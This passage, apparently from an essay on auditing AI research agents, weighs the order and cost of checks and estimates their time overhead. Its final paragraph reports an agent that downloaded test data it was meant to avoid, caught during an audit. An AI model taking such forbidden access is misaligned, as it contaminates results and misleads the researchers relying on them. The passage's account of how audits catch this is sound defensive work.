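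The cheapest checks usually belong first, because an early failure makes the later ones unnecessary. If checking stops at the first error found, running check A before check B costs on average

*c*ᴀ + (1 − *pd*ᴀ) × *c*ʙ

where *c* is the cost of a check. Comparing this with the reverse order shows that A should go first if *d*ᴀ ÷ *c*ᴀ is larger than *d*ʙ ÷ *c*ʙ. In other words, the checks should run in order of how many errors they catch per dollar. In the table, the costs differ by a factor of 6,000 and the detection rates by a factor of two, so the order is simply from cheap to costly.

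The rule's weakness is that nobody knows these numbers exactly. Planting bugs gives a rough detection rate, and checking random samples gives a rough error rate. The resources a check will need are easier to predict. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes agents that had to choose which of a paper's experiments to rerun within a fixed budget, and reports that the authors' own estimates of running time helped the agents plan. The harm from acting on an error is the easiest number to underestimate, because much of it falls on people outside the laboratory who build on the result, so someone who counts only their own losses will check too little.

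### Whether checking cancels the gain in speed

An obvious objection is that all this checking uses up the time that agents save. It would if every result went through every check, but most results never need more than the first. Take a search like Karpathy's, with 700 five-minute runs and 20 kept changes:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| 700 runs | 58 hours |
| Fixed programs on every run, 10 seconds each | 2 hours |
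| Eight fresh seeds for each of the 20 kept changes | 13 hours |
| AI verifier on each kept change, 10 minutes each | 3 hours |
| Human expert on the combined result | 3 hours |

The checks lengthen the search by 21 hours, or a little over a third. If the search was a hundred times as fast as doing the same work by hand, it is still more than 70 times as fast with the checks. Most of the extra time is computing that needs no human attention, and much of that computing could run in parallel.

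Measured costs support the same conclusion. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent that spent 1 hour 42 minutes and $9.86 trying to beat a record in mathematics without human help. The first audit cost $1.32 and found that the record was out of date, which prevented a false discovery. A later independent check cost 19 cents. Together, the two checks made up 15% of the total cost.

The objection is stronger when experiments are expensive. Repeating a month-long training run eight times is impractical, and a result that only an expert can judge may wait days for review. In those cases, a laboratory has to choose between moving more slowly and accepting more risk, and the rule at least helps it estimate how much delay or risk each choice involves.

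Skipping checks can also waste time. While auditing an earlier run of their system, Queen and colleagues found that the agent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. They restored the state saved after the fifth round, blocked the download and repeated the work from there. Finding such a fault later means repeating more rounds.
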